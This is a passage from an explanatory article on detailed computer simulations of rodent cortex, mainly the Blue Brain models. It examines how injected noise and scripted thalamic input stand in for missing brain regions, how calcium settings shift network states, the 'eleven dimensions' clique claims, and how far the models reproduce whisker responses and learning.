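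Because the calibration targets firing rates, a match to average firing rates is no evidence that the model is right. Better evidence is that populations missing more synapses needed more conductance. The calibration did not use the number of missing synapses, so this suggests that the noise has roughly the same effect as the synapses it replaces.

The noise can also compensate for mistakes. *A connectome manipulation framework for the systematic and reproducible study* simplified the wiring in five ways, then recalibrated the noise for each version so that all would show lifelike spontaneous activity. The amount of noise is whatever a particular circuit needs to reach its target, so it doesn't measure what the rest of a rat's brain sends to this tissue.

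### Steady current, calcium and scripted thalamic spikes

The 2015 column used a cruder substitute. Markram and colleagues injected a steady current into each cell body. In their lifelike simulations, they mostly set it between 90 and 100% of the smallest current that would make the cell fire. At 100%, every cell is on the verge of firing, and chance events such as the random release of transmitter determine when it does.

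A later study of the same column, *The Role of Hub Neurons in Modulating Cortical Dynamics*, used a noisy version of this current to make up for both missing long-range connections and missing neuromodulators, which influence the cortex in very different ways.

The modellers also have to choose a calcium level. Markram and colleagues cite measurements of 0.9 to 1.1 millimoles per litre in living animals. Isbister and colleagues used 1.05 or 1.1. The 2015 team's usual 1.25 is closer to the 1.2 to 1.3 measured as animals pass from waking to sleep. A small change in calcium can move the simulated circuit into a different state. The simulated level stays where the modellers set it, although in a living brain it shifts as the animal falls asleep.

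To imitate a touch, the team activates virtual fibres from the thalamus. These fibres form synapses in the cortex but don't belong to any simulated thalamic cell, so the cortex can't affect them. In 2015 the team represented the flick of a whisker by making 60 fibres spike once, all at the same time.

Isbister and colleagues made the timing more realistic. They activated 5, 10 or 15% of the fibres that reach the central column and gave each active fibre a spike time drawn at random from a distribution. That distribution was recorded in the thalamus of anaesthetised rats while an experimenter moved their whiskers. For a second stimulus, they used recordings from awake mice touching an object with their whiskers. The fibres can carry any pattern of spikes, but the modellers must fix the pattern before the simulation starts.

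Other studies based on this model have adopted the same settings, so the limits of the stand-ins apply to them too. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG*, for example, uses the same kind of noise and activates 10% of the fibres.

### Inputs from named regions

The Allen Institute's model of the mouse visual cortex replaces the thalamus with 17,400 filters, each of which responds to a particular pattern in space and time. *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* describes how the modellers show the filters an image or a film. Each filter calculates a firing rate, and the software turns the rate into random spikes, which carry information about the scene to the simulated cortex. The cortex can't influence the filters.

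The model's background input comes from one random source that fires 1,000 times a second and excites every neuron, with a strength that depends on the type of cell. All the neurons therefore receive the same random spikes, whereas in Blue Brain's model each neuron's input is unrelated to the others'. Real input probably lies between these extremes.

The Allen team delivered input through the dendrites and also retuned the circuit's internal connections. Isbister and colleagues point out that the team found a single state of activity. Isbister and colleagues adjusted only the noise and found a range of states, some closer to anaesthesia and others to waking.

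*Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* (Dura-Bernal, Neymotin and colleagues, 2023) specifies the sources of input in more detail. The small simulated piece of mouse motor cortex receives spikes from two thalamic and five cortical regions. For some of these, experiments had mapped where the incoming fibres contact the dendrites of particular cell types, and the team placed the synapses accordingly. To represent quiet waking, they had all seven regions fire at up to 5 spikes per second.

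To represent movement, the team raised the upper limit for the motor thalamus to 10 and imitated a surge of noradrenaline. Noradrenaline reduces a current called $I_h$, which affects how layer 5 cells that project to the brainstem and spinal cord combine their inputs, so the team lowered the conductance for $I_h$ in these cells from 75% to 25% of its full value. The cells' average firing rate rose from 1.5 to 11.9 spikes per second.

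The results fit recordings better for the layer as a whole than for the cell type. In the deeper part of layer 5, the firing rate rose from 4.1 to 6.9 spikes per second in the model and from 5.9 to 8.4 in mice. But the experimenters had recorded only three cells of the type whose $I_h$ the model changes. One fired faster, by about as much as the model predicts, and the other two fired more slowly.

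### Adding acetylcholine and other neuromodulators

Changing one conductance captures only a small part of what neuromodulators do. Acetylcholine can excite or inhibit a cell, alter the chance that a synapse releases transmitter, and change how strongly the receiving cell responds, according to *Cellular, Synaptic and Network Effects of Acetylcholine in the Neocortex*, a review for the Blue Brain Project by Colangelo, Shichkova and colleagues (2019). These effects differ between types of cell and connection, and experimenters have measured only some of them.

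In *Data-Driven Modeling of Cholinergic Modulation of Neural Microcircuits* (2018), Ramaswamy, Colangelo and Markram added two of these effects to the 2015 column. They injected extra current into every cell and lowered the probability of release at every synapse, by amounts that depended on the acetylcholine dose. At low doses the column produced slow, synchronous waves, and at high doses its activity became faster and less synchronous. Animals show a similar change from deep sleep to waking.

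The team did not tune the model to produce this result, but it is less surprising than it seems, because Markram and colleagues had already shown that the column's state depends on how much current its cells receive and how reliably its synapses release transmitter. These are the two things the acetylcholine model changes. The model also assumes that all cells and synapses respond to acetylcholine in the same way, which the team knew was a simplification.

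A more recent version includes the fibres that release these chemicals. In *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*, Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) stained brain tissue from two-week-old rats and measured the density of three kinds of fibre in each layer: those releasing acetylcholine, those releasing serotonin, and those releasing dopamine or its chemical relatives. They then added virtual fibres that run straight up through the column from layer 6, and placed release sites on the dendrites to match the measured densities.

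In this model, the release of a neuromodulator opens an extra conductance that raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. The team could confine the effect to the cell at the release site or let the chemical spread through nearby tissue. Acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin all made the network less synchronous. For acetylcholine, the simulations matched experiments better when the chemical acted at synapses or spread only weakly.

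The fibres and their density are therefore realistic, but the chemical effects are not. Acetylcholine also suppresses potassium currents inside the cell and inhibits transmitter release, but the 2026 model reduces all of this to a change in voltage and leaves out the slower chemical reactions inside cells. In both models, the experimenters decide when the chemical arrives and how much. In an animal, that depends on brainstem and basal forebrain cells, which receive signals from the rest of the brain.

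### What noise cannot carry

Noise can replace much of the excitation from the missing brain regions, because whether a cell fires depends mainly on its total input. But those regions do more than excite the cortex.

| Missing source | What the stand-in provides | What it leaves out | Would a whole-cortex model supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other cortical areas | An average level of excitation | Information from those areas, and their replies | Yes |
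| Thalamus | Excitation, and spikes prepared in advance | Replies to signals from the cortex | No |
| Brainstem and basal forebrain | Extra excitability and fixed settings | Chemical changes that follow the animal's state | No |
| Body and surroundings | A prepared stimulus | The consequences of the animal's own movements | No |

The noise lacks content because the conductance in the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck equation doesn't depend on anything outside the equation, whereas spikes from a visual area vary with what the animal sees. An *eLife* reviewer raised a related problem in the published peer review. Real inputs to the cortex tend to be correlated, so that many cells receive versions of the same few patterns, but the model gives each cell independent noise. Isbister and colleagues agreed, and predicted that correlated input would make the model's spontaneous activity more correlated too.

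Better noise could fix the correlations, but it would still not respond to the cortex. In an animal, signals from the cortex change what the thalamus sends back. For example, when the motor cortex moves a whisker and the whisker meets something, a touch signal follows. The simulations have no such loops. If the modellers switched off half the cortex and ran the simulation again, they could deliver the same noise and thalamic spikes. Blue Brain's separate model of a thalamic circuit contains some of the cells needed to close one of these loops, but it is not part of the cortical simulations.

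### What a whole cortex would restore

Simulating the whole cortex would supply most of the missing synapses, because few come from the thalamus. But these few carry nearly all the information about the outside world, and the neuromodulators also come from outside the cortex. The number of missing synapses is therefore a poor measure of what a cortex-only simulation still lacks.

The full somatosensory model gives some idea of what happens when modeled connections supply input that noise would otherwise stand in for. Its longer-range connections increase the number of internal synapses per neuron by 45%. In most places the signals arriving through them were only weakly correlated, and Isbister and colleagues concluded that they probably act much like independent noise. In a few strongly interconnected areas, both the signals and the local activity were highly correlated. The team had kept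 the noise at the level calibrated for seven columns, so these areas also received more excitation overall, which may partly explain the correlated activity. Even so, independent noise seems to be a poor substitute for the cortical input to these areas, though a fair one elsewhere.

The 2025 mouse cortex simulation contains all the cortical areas, so signals between them could in principle replace much of the noise, and it might need less outside input than the somatosensory model did. The somatosensory model was silent at first, but it lacked most of its excitatory synapses, so its silence doesn't show that a whole cortex would be silent.

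An ideal cortical simulation could have a much better stand-in. Suppose someone recorded every thalamic spike and every change in neuromodulator levels in an awake mouse, then played the recording into a perfect copy of its cortex. The input would have the right content, correlations and chemistry, but it would not respond to the cortex. Because transmitter release is partly random, the copy's activity would soon differ from the original's, and the recording would not change in response.

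The modellers could prevent this by making every random event in the copy turn out as it did in the mouse. The input would then match the cortex's activity at every moment, but it still would not depend on that activity. Alternatively, they could simulate the thalamus, brainstem and body, but then the system would no longer be a cortex alone.

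## Spontaneous activity in the simulated cortex

A living cortex stays active even when nothing is happening to the animal, and the pattern of this spontaneous activity changes as the animal falls asleep or goes under anaesthesia. The simulated cortex also has several patterns. Which one appears depends mainly on the calcium level and how much excitation the modellers inject, and a small change in either can switch the whole circuit to another pattern.

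### From slow bursts to irregular firing

Markram and colleagues first ran the 2015 column under the same conditions as their cell recordings, with 2.0 mM calcium. They injected a steady current into every cell body, and the column fired in a synchronous burst about once a second. Each burst started in layer 5, spread down to layer 6 and then up to layers 4, 3 and 2. The team also built a virtual brain slice of about 140,000 neurons, which burst at the same slow rhythm. Slices of living cortex also fire in slow bursts.

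At 1.0 mM, close to the level in an awake animal, the bursts disappeared and the cells fired irregularly, mostly at unrelated times. The team calls this the asynchronous state and the bursting the synchronous state.

They attribute this to the shift towards inhibition that lower calcium brings. Lowering calcium from 2.0 to 1.3 mM changed the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory responses by a factor of about 3.5. The release curve described earlier gives a similar figure. Between those two levels, release between pyramidal cells falls to 22% of its original value, but release onto the inhibitory cells that target cell bodies falls only to 73%. The drive to these inhibitory cells therefore becomes about 3.4 times stronger relative to the excitation between pyramidal cells.

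At high calcium, the pyramidal cells excite one another faster than inhibition can respond, so a local rise in firing grows into a burst. When the team triggered activity at one spot, it spread at an accelerating speed in the synchronous state, but in the asynchronous state it spread at a constant speed and died out within 25 milliseconds. As expected from this account, silencing the inhibitory cells that target cell bodies made the network more synchronous, and silencing pyramidal cells made it less so. Calcium is therefore only one of several things that can move the circuit between states.

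The team then tested the prediction by placing slices of rat cortex on an array of 60 electrodes and changing the calcium in the surrounding fluid. Neurons in the slices fired in slow bursts at high calcium and irregularly at low calcium, as they had in the simulation. This is good evidence that the model captures how isolated cortex responds to calcium, but much weaker evidence about intact animals, because the slices, like the model, had no thalamus or brainstem.

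The switch between states is sharp. In versions of the column based on five different rats, it happened at calcium levels between 1.23 and 1.31 mM. At a fixed 1.25 mM, the same type of cell responded quite differently from one version to another. Much of this variation disappeared when the team set each version at the same distance from its own transition.

The transition also depends on the size of the circuit. Small pieces of the column needed more calcium to burst, but the calcium threshold stopped falling at about the size of the full column, and no new behaviour appeared in a network three times larger. Markram and colleagues took this as evidence that the column is the smallest functional unit of cortical processing. New behaviour did appear in the larger somatosensory model once the modellers added connections between distant parts, which weakens that conclusion.

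### Four regimes

Markram and colleagues repeated the simulations at many combinations of calcium level and injected current and sorted the results into four regimes. They call activity regenerative if it triggers more activity as it spreads, and non-regenerative if it stays local and fades.

| Regime | Calcium | Injected current | Activity without a stimulus | Response to a stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
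| Evoked regenerative | High | Low | Little or none | All-or-nothing, spreading across the network |
| Spontaneous regenerative | High | High | Synchronous bursts, about one a second | All-or-nothing, spreading across the network |
| Evoked non-regenerative | Low | Low | Little or none | Graded and local |
| Spontaneous non-regenerative | Low | High | Irregular firing, with faster rhythms of about 10 to 20 cycles a second | Graded and local |

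The spontaneous non-regenerative regime most resembles a living brain, especially near its border with bursting. At 1.25 mM, excitatory cells fired about once a second on average and inhibitory cells six times. The excitatory signals reaching different cells were strongly correlated, but inhibition rose and fell with them and cancelled most of the effect. Cells fired mainly when excitation got ahead of inhibition, for less than 10 milliseconds at a time. Theorists had shown that such cancellation could explain why neighbouring cells in living cortex fire so independently, and the model produced it without being designed to.

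Some cells in living cortex, nicknamed choristers, fire in step with the population around them, while others, nicknamed soloists, do not. Both kinds appeared in the column when the team simulated 800 seconds of activity just below the transition. The choristers were mostly pyramidal cells and the soloists mostly inhibitory ones. There were somewhat more choristers than in recordings from animals.

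Both kinds disappeared at lower calcium, further into the asynchronous regime. This is a difficulty for the model because the column behaves most like a living brain at about 1.25 mM, well above the level in awake animals. Either the column's transition happens at the wrong calcium level, or the missing input would have changed the activity enough to restore these features.

### Firing rates and bursting in the larger model

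The somatosensory model does better here because it produces lifelike activity at 1.05 mM calcium. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, Isbister and colleagues report that the states of its seven calibrated columns form a continuous range. Raising the calcium or the target rate, or making the noise steadier, caused larger fluctuations shared by many cells. Activity was stable in 59 of the calibrated settings, but the one with the highest calcium, highest target rate and steadiest noise produced network-wide bursting, which the team compares to epilepsy.

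At the preferred setting, the target firing rates were 30% of those recorded in animals, because electrodes miss many quiet cells. The average rate in every layer was just below one spike per second. Most cells fired rarely and a few fired often, so the distribution of rates had a long tail, as in living cortex. The calibration targeted the average rates but not the shape of their distribution, so the long tail is a success for the model. In 50-second simulations at this setting and another with a higher target, between 7% and 43% of cells fired at least once, depending on cell type.

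Activity was more correlated in the deep layers than near the surface. To find out why, the team compared each population's firing rate with and without its connections to the rest of the model. The connections affected firing rates more in the deep layers, so cells there depend more on one another and less on the injected noise. The alternative wiring based on electron microscopy made the activity slightly less correlated at most settings, but the model still produced the range of states.

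When Isbister and colleagues simulated the whole somatosensory model, activity was stable with target firing rates of up to 25% of recorded rates. At 30%, the target that had worked best in the seven columns, the full model went into network-wide bursting. Even with the 25% target, the busiest areas fired at 30 to 35% of recorded rates. The team predicts from this that the real tissue could not sustain higher rates without bursting. That prediction seems too strong, because the noise was still at the level set for seven columns, and the bursting may have happened only because the cells were receiving too much excitation.

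In the strongly interconnected areas of the full model, the high correlations came mostly from layer 6, where cells fired together in short packets. Recordings from rats show similar packets in layers 5 and 6, so the model may be reproducing a real feature, but in too few layers.

### Chaos and reliable responses

Since chance decides whether each synapse releases transmitter, two runs of the same model will differ. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, measured how quickly. They ran the 2015 column, saved its complete state at one moment, and resumed from that state twice with different random numbers. They then compared the voltage of each cell in the two runs and calculated how much of the initial similarity remained:

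$$s(t)=\frac{r(t)-r_\infty}{1-r_\infty}$$

Here $r(t)$ is the correlation between the two runs, averaged over all cells, and $r_\infty$ is the correlation between runs that started from different states. The similarity $s$ is 1 when the runs are identical and 0 when they are no more alike than unrelated runs. Over the first 40 milliseconds, $s$ fell roughly as $e^{-t/\tau}$, with $\tau = 11.5$ milliseconds, so less than a fifth of the similarity was left after 20 milliseconds. The runs remained slightly more alike than unrelated runs for about 200 milliseconds.

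Random release alone could make two runs differ, so the team tested for chaos by fixing all the random numbers and adding one extra spike in one of the column's 31,000 cells. The runs still diverged. They did so more slowly than with random release, but ended up about as far apart. A tiny pulse of current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds had the same effect. The circuit is therefore chaotic in the sense that it amplifies very small disturbances.

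The team also did the reverse. They kept the noise but fed each cell a fixed recording of its neighbours' spikes, so the network could not amplify the noise. The voltages still differed between runs, but less than before. The full variability comes from noise and amplification together, and most of the noise comes from the synapses.

The column still responded quite reliably to spikes from the thalamus, though this seems to leave little room for precise signals. When Nolte and colleagues repeated the same thalamic input 30 times, some cells fired at almost exactly the same moments each time. Thalamic fibres make up only 7% of the connections onto cells in layer 4 and even less in layers 5 and 6, so they could hardly have produced this reliability alone. To check, the team gave each cell its usual thalamic spikes but replaced the spikes from its cortical neighbours with ones recorded when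 there was no stimulus. Only a small group of cells in layer 4 remained as reliable as before. The rest needed the cortical circuit to amplify the thalamic signal and pass it on.

Reliability rose sharply as calcium approached 1.25 mM and levelled off above it. Above that level, the network began to burst and its responses no longer distinguished one stimulus from another. The thalamic spikes were identical in every trial, so these results set an upper limit on how reliable the column can be.

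If its cells were as noisy as the column's, the activity of the perfect copy of a mouse's cortex imagined earlier would diverge from the original's within tens of milliseconds, although the recorded thalamic spikes would repeatedly bring some cells back into step. Chaos does not distinguish the column's states, because the runs diverged at about the same speed whether the column was bursting or firing irregularly.

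### Cliques, cavities and "eleven dimensions"

The best-known claim about the column's activity is that the brain creates structures in eleven dimensions, as newspapers reported in 2017. The reports were based on *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* (Reimann, Nolte and colleagues, 2017), which studied the column's wiring by counting groups of cells that are all connected to one another.

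In a directed clique, the cells can be ordered so that each one sends a connection to every cell after it. The first cell only sends signals within the group, and the last only receives them. Four cells form six pairs. If each pair has a single one-way connection, there are $2^6=64$ possible arrangements, of which 24 are directed cliques and the other 40 contain loops.

Mathematicians give a clique of $n$ cells the dimension $n-1$, because two connected points form a line, three form a triangle and four form a solid tetrahedron. A seven-dimensional clique is therefore eight cells in ordinary space with a connection between every pair. Reimann and colleagues found cliques of up to six or seven dimensions, depending on the version of the column.

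The number eleven comes from the publicity. In the press release *Blue Brain Team Discovers a Multi-Dimensional Universe in Brain Networks* (2017), Markram said that some networks had "structures with up to eleven dimensions", which would mean twelve interconnected cells. The University of Aberdeen's *Scientists discover 'hidden' structures within the brain* gave seven as the number of dimensions found and eleven or more as a possibility. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *The "Eleven Dimensional" Brain?*, called the headlines completely misleading but thought the paper itself interesting.

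The column has far more cliques than a comparable random network would. In a random network of $N$ cells, where each cell connects to any other with probability $p$, the expected number of four-cell directed cliques is about $N^4p^6$. With the column's 31,000 cells and 8 million connections, that is roughly 300,000. Reimann and colleagues counted as many as 80 million in the column.

Neuroskeptic wondered whether the model had so many cliques simply because nearby cells are more likely to connect. The team had tested this with a control network that kept the usual connection rates for each distance and pair of cell types, and found far fewer cliques. They had also recorded from up to 12 cells at a time in real slices and found small cliques more often than in equivalent samples from the model. But both the column and the control network were simulations, and the slice recordings could not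 reveal large cliques.

Egas Santander, Pokorny and colleagues largely answered the objection in *Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes* (2024), using wiring data from real brains. They found more cliques in the electron-microscope map of mouse visual cortex than in random networks, even those with the same connection rates at each distance. This excess was weaker in Blue Brain's model, so the model seems to understate this feature of real cortex.

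The team's second kind of structure, the cavity, is a hollow space enclosed by cliques. For example, eight triangular cliques can join along their edges to form a hollow octahedron. Adding a connection across the middle fills the space with solid tetrahedra, so the cavity disappears. The column had cavities of dimension five, while none of the control networks had any above dimension four. After a stimulus, the active connections formed simple cavities, then more complex ones, and then the cavities disappeared, within about a tenth of a second.

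The activity of two connected cells was more correlated if they belonged to larger cliques, and most correlated if they were the last two cells in a clique's order, which receive the most shared input. According to the thesis *Untangling emergent cortical dynamics*, this effect became much weaker when simpler wiring with fewer cliques replaced the original. In the somatosensory model, cells in larger cliques also fired faster, but only while the connections between cells were switched on.

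Egas Santander and colleagues asked what function the cliques might serve. Cells that fire independently can together carry more information, while cells that fire at the same time repeat one another, which protects the information against noise. Groups with many cliques were generally better protected but carried less information. The groups with the most cliques had little or no extra protection to make up for the lost information. They still seemed to help the rest of the network, because their presence made cells elsewhere respond more reliably. A cortex that has some groups with many cliques and others with few may get some of the benefits of each.

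Reimann and colleagues conjecture that cliques represent features of a stimulus and cavities represent associations between them. In the press release, Markram speculated that memories might be "hiding" in the cavities. The experiments show that wiring shapes correlations, but they do not test either idea. A clique's dimension depends only on the number of connected cells in it, so it does not measure anything about experience. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* also has more large cliques than a random network would.

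### Waking, deep sleep and anaesthesia

In an awake animal, cortical cells mostly fire irregularly, and their firing is only weakly correlated. In deep sleep, large groups of cells switch together between an active "up" state and a silent "down" state, about once a second or more slowly. The effects of anaesthesia vary by drug, but many drugs produce slow waves similar to those of deep sleep, and high doses can silence the cortex between bursts of activity.

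The simulations reproduce much of the activity pattern of the waking cortex. Both Blue Brain models show irregular firing, low average firing rates, and inhibition that closely follows excitation. The somatosensory model also shows the long-tailed distribution of firing rates.

The bursts resemble deep sleep less closely. Those in the 2015 column have about the right rhythm, and as an animal falls asleep, its calcium rises close to the level of the column's transition. But it stays far below the 2.0 mM at which the team first saw the bursts. Markram and colleagues acknowledge that the column does not reproduce the up and down states of living animals. They suggest that these states may require the thalamus, connections with other cortical areas, neuromodulators, or cells with rhythms of their own, most of which the column lacks.

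The somatosensory model's responses to simulated touch came closest to recordings from anaesthetised rats when the target rates were lower and the noise was steadier than in the settings that best matched awake mice. This difference is in the direction expected for anaesthesia, but the model contains no anaesthetic. Isbister and colleagues changed only the settings, and the two sets of recordings also involved different species and different kinds of touch.

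A simulation can fire like a waking cortex without being awake in any other sense. Cortical activity is also fast and irregular during REM sleep, when people have their most vivid dreams. The real slices on the electrode array, which were small pieces of tissue in a dish, also fired irregularly at low calcium. Theorists had produced the same kind of activity in much simpler networks just by balancing excitation and inhibition. The pattern is easy to obtain, and the modellers looked for settings that would produce it in their simulations.

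In an animal, the brainstem and other regions keep the cortex in its waking state and can change that state, as when a loud noise wakes the animal from sleep. The simulated cortex stays in whatever state its settings produce, and nothing inside it can alter those settings. Neurologists who want to know whether an unresponsive patient is conscious don't rely on spontaneous activity alone. Some also stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse to see how complex the response is.

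A simulation's firing pattern can still be evidence against its being conscious. People are usually unconscious during seizures that involve the whole cortex, and often have no experiences to report when woken from deep sleep. A theory that attributes this to the synchronous firing itself would rule out consciousness in the 2015 column at 2.0 mM calcium, but not at 1.25 mM. Under such a theory, whether the column is a candidate for consciousness depends on the calcium level the modellers choose.

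## Responses to stimuli, and what the models do not reproduce

A lifelike response to touch is a harder test of a simulated cortex than lifelike activity at rest, because even a simple network can fire irregularly. The signal has to arrive in the right layers, reach the others in the right order and fade at the right speed. Blue Brain's two models reproduce much of this response to the flick of a whisker, but none of the experiments required the simulated cortex to use the signal for anything.

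### A simulated flick of a whisker

Markram and colleagues compared the 2015 column with recordings from the whisker area of anaesthetised adult rats. After a single pulse through 60 thalamic fibres, most cells that responded did so within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells in layers 4 and 5 generally fired first, as in the rats. Fewer cells reduced their firing than in the rats. The team adjusted no parameters to fit these recordings, a policy it called "zero tweak", but it ran the tests close to the transition to bursting, where the column is most lifelike.

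The team also delivered pulses at two places in the column and checked whether layer 5 pyramidal cells responded differently to each. Many did when the places were 150 micrometres apart, and a few did at 50 micrometres. The timing of a cell's first spike distinguished the two places better than its number of spikes did. An experimenter can tell from the spikes which place was stimulated, but the simulation doesn't show that other cells in the column use this information.

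Isbister and colleagues tested the larger model more thoroughly in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*. They fed in the recorded thalamic spikes ten times, at one-second intervals. Three proportions of active fibres (5, 10 and 15%) and different settings for calcium, noise and target firing rate gave 72 combinations. A combination passed the first test if every population of cells met these conditions:

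- The response came no more than 10 milliseconds later than in the rats.
- It fell to half its peak no more than 10 milliseconds later than in the rats, and to a quarter no more than 40 milliseconds later.
- Firing did not rise again after the initial decay.

Twenty-one combinations passed, and their responses stayed within 600 micrometres of the stimulated spot. These combinations formed a single region of low calcium, noisy background input and low firing rates. The team takes this as further evidence that electrodes overestimate how fast cortical cells fire. That inference is reasonable because the test did not involve firing rates at rest.

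However, the test was lenient, because it excluded responses that were too late or too long but not ones that were too early or too short. In the published peer review of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, a reviewer added that the delay before a response probably depends largely on distance and the number of synapses the signal crosses. If so, correct delays are weak evidence of what the circuit does with the signal.

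To compare response strength, the team divided each population's peak firing rate by its rate before the stimulus. If electrodes overestimate both rates by the same factor, the error cancels. The table combines these results with those on timing.

| Cells | What matches the rats | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3, excitatory | Delay | Response too short and slightly too strong |
| Layer 4, excitatory | Delay | Response too long and slightly too weak |
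| Layer 4, inhibitory | Strength | Response starts too late |
| Layer 5, excitatory | Delay and decay | Response slightly too weak |
| Layers 2, 3 and 5, inhibitory | Delay, decay and strength | No clear mismatch |

Layer 1 hardly responded, and the main set of recordings did not cover layer 6. The most revealing error is the late inhibition in layer 4, where most thalamic input arrives. In the model, thalamic fibres contact every dendrite in a layer with equal probability. The team suspects that real fibres favour parvalbumin cells, which are inhibitory and mostly target cell bodies.

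Isbister and colleagues predict that 2 to 9% of the cells in a population respond to a flick, somewhat fewer than the 10 to 20% experimenters have reported. Most of the cells that respond fire only once, as in animals.

All these comparisons use data from the whisker area, which the model leaves out. The reviewer objected, and the team replied that it knew of no similar recordings from the areas it had modelled. The results are therefore better evidence that the model behaves like sensory cortex in general than that it reproduces those particular areas.

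### Three laboratory experiments repeated in software

The team recreated five laboratory experiments in all. It used two of them, the whisker flick and a similar experiment with awake mice, to choose the model's settings, so those two count as calibration. The other three are better tests because the team ran them with the settings it had already chosen.

In the first of these, Varani and colleagues had moved a rodent's whisker while silencing pyramidal cells in layer 4 with optogenetics, which makes selected cells respond to light. This weakened the voltage response of pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3. Isbister and colleagues imitated the light in their simulation with an inhibitory current and got the same result. Almost any model in which layer 4 excites the layers above would give that result, but the simulation also let the team separate causes that the animal experiment could not.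 When they cut only the direct connections from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3, the response weakened by almost the same amount, which suggests that layer 4 acts on those cells directly rather than through inhibitory cells. Cutting the input from layer 5 had much less effect, and cutting the input from layer 6 had almost none.

In the second experiment, Shapiro and colleagues had studied how inhibitory cells change the response to contrast in the visual cortex of mice. Isbister and colleagues repeated it in their model by sending moving striped patterns through the fibres that normally carry touch. In both the mice and the model, activating the parvalbumin cells increased their own contrast tuning and reduced that of pyramidal cells. The mice also had somatostatin cells, another inhibitory type, with clear contrast tuning, but the model had no somatostatin cells tuned this way.

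A reviewer then suggested looking for a stranger effect known from living mice, in which exciting parvalbumin cells makes them fire less. According to theorists, these inhibitory cells suppress the pyramidal cells so strongly that they cut off most of their own input. The team found the effect in layer 6 of the model, but only at high contrast. This is one of the model's better successes because the team had fixed its settings before anyone proposed the test.

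The third experiment measured how well inhibitory cells pick up a signal from pyramidal cells. In brain slices, Prince and colleagues had produced a readable signal by stimulating ten pyramidal cells. In the simulation, ten cells produced almost no signal, and it became clear in all three groups of inhibitory cells only with about 1,000. Isbister and colleagues had expected a difference, because synapses are less reliable and background activity is higher in a living brain than in a slice, so the result is a prediction about living animals and only a weak test of the model.

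### Spread to a second area

When the team stimulated the forelimb area of the full somatosensory model, the local response was much like the one in the seven columns. But several distant places also responded, because the full model has longer-range connections. Activity reached strongly connected areas after 60 to 100 milliseconds.

In the main area that responded, only layer 6 became active. A follow-up study by Sirio Bolaños-Puchet and Michael Reimann found two kinds of long-range pathway in the model. The signal had travelled along a feedback pathway, the kind whose fibres end mostly in layers 1 and 6. The team told a reviewer that it knew of no data confirming that the same thing happens in animals. Layer 6 also had the most synchronised spontaneous activity in the full model, so the response may have been limited to that layer because of the model's settings.

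The experiment shows that a local stimulus can influence a distant part of the simulated cortex, but not that the second area extracts anything from the signal. Both areas also serve the same sense.

### Learning without a task

In most of these simulations, the lasting strength of each synapse never changes. Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*, added long-term learning to seven columns of the somatosensory model, with 211,712 neurons. They used a rule that depends on calcium inside the receiving dendrite, which rises when the cells on both sides of a synapse are active together. In its usual form, the rule is

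$$\tau\frac{d\rho}{dt}=-\rho(1-\rho)(\rho_*-\rho)+\gamma_p(1-\rho)\,\Theta(c-\theta_p)-\gamma_d\,\rho\,\Theta(c-\theta_d)$$

Here $\rho$ is the efficacy of the synapse, from 0 (fully weakened) to 1 (fully strengthened), and $c$ is a running measure of calcium. The function $\Theta$ is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. Moderate calcium, above $\theta_d$ but below $\theta_p$, switches on only the last term, which weakens the synapse at a rate set by $\gamma_d$. High calcium also switches on the middle term, which strengthens it at a rate set by $\gamma_p$. When calcium is low, only the first term remains, which slowly moves $\rho$ towards 0 if $\rho$ is below $\rho_*$ and towards 1 if it is above, so a large enough change can last. The model then converts $\rho$ into the synapse's conductance and its probability of releasing transmitter.

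The team presented ten patterns of thalamic input in random order, one every half second, for ten simulated minutes. Fewer than 18% of connections changed, and most of the change happened in the first minute or two. More connections weakened than strengthened, but the increases were larger. Firing rates remained stable. In another run, the team raised the calcium around the cells so that the network burst in synchrony, and learning returned it to irregular firing within a minute. After learning, the network responded more reliably and more specifically to each pattern.

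Much of the change involved cell assemblies, groups of neurons that repeatedly fire together. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that such groups underlie thought. An earlier study of the same model, *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, examined which features of the wiring predict that a cell will join an assembly. Cells were more likely to join if they received many connections from an assembly that fired just before, especially when the synapses were close together on a dendrite. The study explicitly did not address any link between assemblies and cognitive processes.

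In the peer review of the learning study, one reviewer wrote that it was "not clear what the network learns to do". Ecker and colleagues replied that they had not designed the model for a task, and that nobody has settled what learning means in a primary sensory area. They think the job of such an area is to represent features of stimuli, and they take the more specific responses as evidence of this kind of learning. This is reasonable, but they didn't test whether the network could use the changes to recognise a pattern or anticipate the next one. Another reviewer noticed that the features of the model that agreed with electron-microscope data from mouse cortex were largely present before learning. The agreement therefore supports the original wiring more than the learning rule.

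Only the larger of the two Blue Brain models can store lasting changes, and only at synapses between excitatory cells in the version with the learning rule. No experiment has shown either model recalling anything. Neither has a goal, a reward or a body to move, and the output fibres that would run to the brainstem and spinal cord have nothing to act on. The models therefore cannot report a stimulus, as a person does by pressing a button or a trained mouse does by licking a spout. The developers' summary of the 2025 mouse cortex contains no tests of this kind.

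### The case against so much detail

Before the first column appeared, critics had already complained about the absence of behaviour. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014), the neuroscientists Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent objected that the project had removed cognitive neuroscience from its core. They thought it was turning into an expensive exercise in database management and computer design that would not explain how the brain works.

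In *The use and abuse of large-scale brain models*, published the same year, Chris Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo argued more constructively that large models should be closely tied to behaviour and that modellers should be able to vary the amount of detail. Eliasmith's group had already built Spaun, a model of 2.5 million point neurons that performs eight simple tasks. It receives images of digits and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Its cells are far less realistic than Blue Brain's, but an observer can tell whether it has given the right answer.

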